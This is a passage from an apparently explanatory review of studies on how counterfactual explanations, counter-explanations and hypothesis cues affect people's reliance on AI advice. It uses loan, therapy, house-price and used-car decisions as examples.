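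With the app that was right, people in the first experiment rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but counterfactuals did not help them predict the app's decisions any better. In the second experiment, people's own decisions were slightly better after counterfactuals, but this depended on the case. Counterfactuals helped more when the correct answer was "under the limit" or "safe", and causal explanations helped more when it was "over the limit" or "unsafe". Celar and Byrne suggest that people learn most from an explanation that mentions the bad outcome. A counterfactual for a rejected loan mentions the good outcome, so a loan officer might learn more about the model from a causal explanation such as "rejected because the applicant has one card".

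### Therapists and wrong assessments

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, showed wrong AI advice to people making decisions. Seven therapists and ten lay people watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth and assessed how well the survivors moved. Participants gave a first assessment, saw the AI's score with an explanation, and then gave a final assessment.

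In one condition, the explanation was a chart of the three features that mattered most to the score. In the other, it was the same chart plus counterfactuals showing, for example, how much smaller certain joint angles would have to be for the score to drop from full to limited movement. Each person assessed eight cases per condition, and the AI was wrong in five of the eight.

Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%. That figure comes from the 29 additional correct decisions among the 136 that participants made in each condition. A more informative comparison separates right advice from wrong:

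| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 fewer, out of 35 cases | 6 more, out of 21 cases |
| Lay people | 28 fewer, out of 50 cases | 4 more, out of 30 cases |

The lay people became much better at rejecting wrong advice and only a little worse at accepting right advice, as the checking hypothesis predicts. The therapists followed wrong advice 31 percentage points less often, but they also followed right advice 29 points less often, so they seem to have become more sceptical of all the advice.

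Scepticism helps when most of the advice is wrong. If a model were right in 80 cases out of 100, the same change in the therapists' behaviour would prevent about 6 mistakes and cause about 23. The right level of trust also depends on how often the AI is right. Participants rated their trust at 74 out of 100 with the chart alone and at 45 with counterfactuals, and Lee and Chew point out that 45 is closer to the AI's success rate of 37.5%. A rating of 45 would have been much too low for a system that was right 90% of the time.

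Wrong advice made people's final assessments less accurate than their first ones, even when they saw counterfactuals. On a 100-point measure of accuracy, the therapists lost 2.8 points with counterfactuals and 8.6 without them, while the lay people lost 14.0 with them and 18.0 without.

Participants also took longer with counterfactuals (75 seconds per decision, compared with 57), so some of the benefit may have come from slowing down. No condition gave the AI's score without an explanation. The result is promising, but it comes from 17 people and needs a larger study with a more accurate AI.

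### Interval counterfactuals

An ordinary counterfactual gives a single point, such as four months of savings and three cards. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, chosen so that the model would accept any combination within the ranges. In the loan example, the ranges might be four to six months of savings and three to five cards. They give the reader some idea of how far the model's approval extends beyond a single point.

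Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested explanations of AI predictions with 236 people who estimated house prices. One group saw only the AI's predictions. The others also saw feature importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals.

People who saw intervals estimated prices more accurately than those who saw no explanation. Point counterfactuals and importance scores had no significant effect on accuracy. But the three types of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another, so it is uncertain whether intervals help more than points. When participants later guessed what the AI would predict for new houses, no group did better than the rest.

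In the last part, participants chose for each house whether to set the price themselves or let the AI set it. Those who had seen intervals chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, but those who had seen point counterfactuals did not.

Röber and colleagues treat this choice as demonstrated trust. It measures reliance, and they don't separate the houses that the AI priced well from those it priced badly. Participants tended to make larger errors when they set the price themselves, so much of the additional reliance was probably sensible. But some of it may have been reliance on the AI's worst predictions, and the design can't show how much.

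The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house. Every group then chose the AI more than half of the time, and the groups did not differ significantly. People who know they are missing information may rely on the AI regardless of which explanation they saw. A loan officer often doesn't know something relevant, such as how secure the applicant's job is, so an effect found when people had all the facts may not occur in loan decisions.

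### Counter-explanations

A counter-explanation gives reasons why the AI's answer may be wrong. It is easy to confuse with a counterfactual because both bring up the opposite answer, but a counterfactual shows how the applicant would have to differ for the model's answer to change, without questioning whether the model is right. For the rejected applicant, a counter-explanation might be that people who have recently moved to the country often have one card for reasons unrelated to how they handle money.

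Srinivasan and Thomason tested counter-explanations with lay people who answered science questions and with doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The simulated AI got roughly two thirds of the problems right.

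People's trust in the AI at the start of a problem strongly predicted whether they followed its advice. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

A language model then wrote one or two reasons why each answer might be wrong. One group of participants always saw these counter-explanations, another saw them only after rating their trust above 8, and a third never saw them. In high-trust decisions, showing them only when trust was high reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% compared with never showing them. Final decisions also became more accurate, so participants weren't just rejecting more advice regardless of whether it was correct.

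Showing counter-explanations on every problem worked less well. When the AI overstated its confidence, people whose trust was high did worse than if they had seen none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stop reading counter-explanations closely when they see them every time.

This design is stronger than most because it has a first decision, known errors and a group without explanations. A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance, even though it gave people no new information. That makes it more plausible that the extra time in Lee and Chew's study contributed to its result.

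A bank would find the method hard to copy. It depends on people rating their trust after every case, and the researchers couldn't predict those ratings well from behaviour alone. Participants also learned immediately whether the AI was right, whereas a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Explanations as hypothesis cues

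Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, propose that whether an explanation persuades people or helps them check the advice depends on which possibilities they have in mind when they judge it. People can keep only a few hypotheses active at once, especially under time pressure, and what they see early on affects which ones they think of. Someone may therefore accept a wrong recommendation after carefully comparing it with too few alternatives.

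On this account, an explanation that supports the AI's answer makes that answer easier to think of and leads people to look for evidence in its favour. An explanation that names a plausible alternative, and the evidence that would distinguish the two, should have the opposite effect. A supportive explanation should do the most harm when people see it before forming their own view, and less once they have some alternatives to compare with the AI's answer.

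Pham and colleagues ran no experiment, but their proposal can be tested. It predicts that two people with equal trust in an AI can rely on it differently, and that the timing of an explanation will change what people consider even if it doesn't change their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason's results partly fit this theory, since their counter-explanations supplied alternatives, but trust played a larger part in their study than it does in the theory.

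It isn't obvious whether a counterfactual is a contrastive explanation. "With three cards, the model would have recommended approval" mentions a different answer, as a contrast would, but it draws the loan officer's attention to cards. It doesn't mention the possibility that matters, which is that the model has misjudged a safe borrower. A counterfactual might therefore narrow what the officer considers, unless the officer already knows enough to find the reference to cards suspicious.

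Pham and colleagues recommend that people form their own judgement and think of at least one alternative before they see the AI's recommendation. A loan officer, for example, could write down a provisional decision and the best argument against it before opening the model's report.

### An applicant who matches the letter exactly

Suppose the applicant opens two cards and reapplies. The model now recommends approval, and the file contains the old letter in which the bank said three cards would have been enough. The applicant now has exactly three. The officer may well take this as confirmation, since the applicant has met the condition the bank named. The officer may also feel that the bank owes the applicant approval, much as applicants may take the letter for a promise.

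But the match adds nothing to the case for approval, because the model's recommendation and the letter come from the same rule and were bound to agree. If anything, the match is a warning. As before, people who opened two cards because of the letter repay too rarely for the bank to break even, so an officer who knows that the applicant got to three cards this way should hesitate to follow the model's recommendation.

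No experiment discussed here tests whether officers make this mistake. The closest evidence concerns another kind of uninformative agreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed.

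Participants who could see that the conclusions agreed followed the advice more often, even though agreement wasn't evidence that the advice was right. Seeing that the conclusions conflicted didn't change their decisions.

An officer might be more careful with a loan, or might recognise a pattern that car buyers wouldn't. A study could test this by giving officers second applications with known outcomes, some from people who had saved and some from people who had only opened cards, and showing the old letter to half of the officers. Meanwhile, a bank could put the date each card was opened next to the model's recommendation. Officers would then be unlikely to mistake two cards opened in the month after the rejection letter for a long record of good borrowing.
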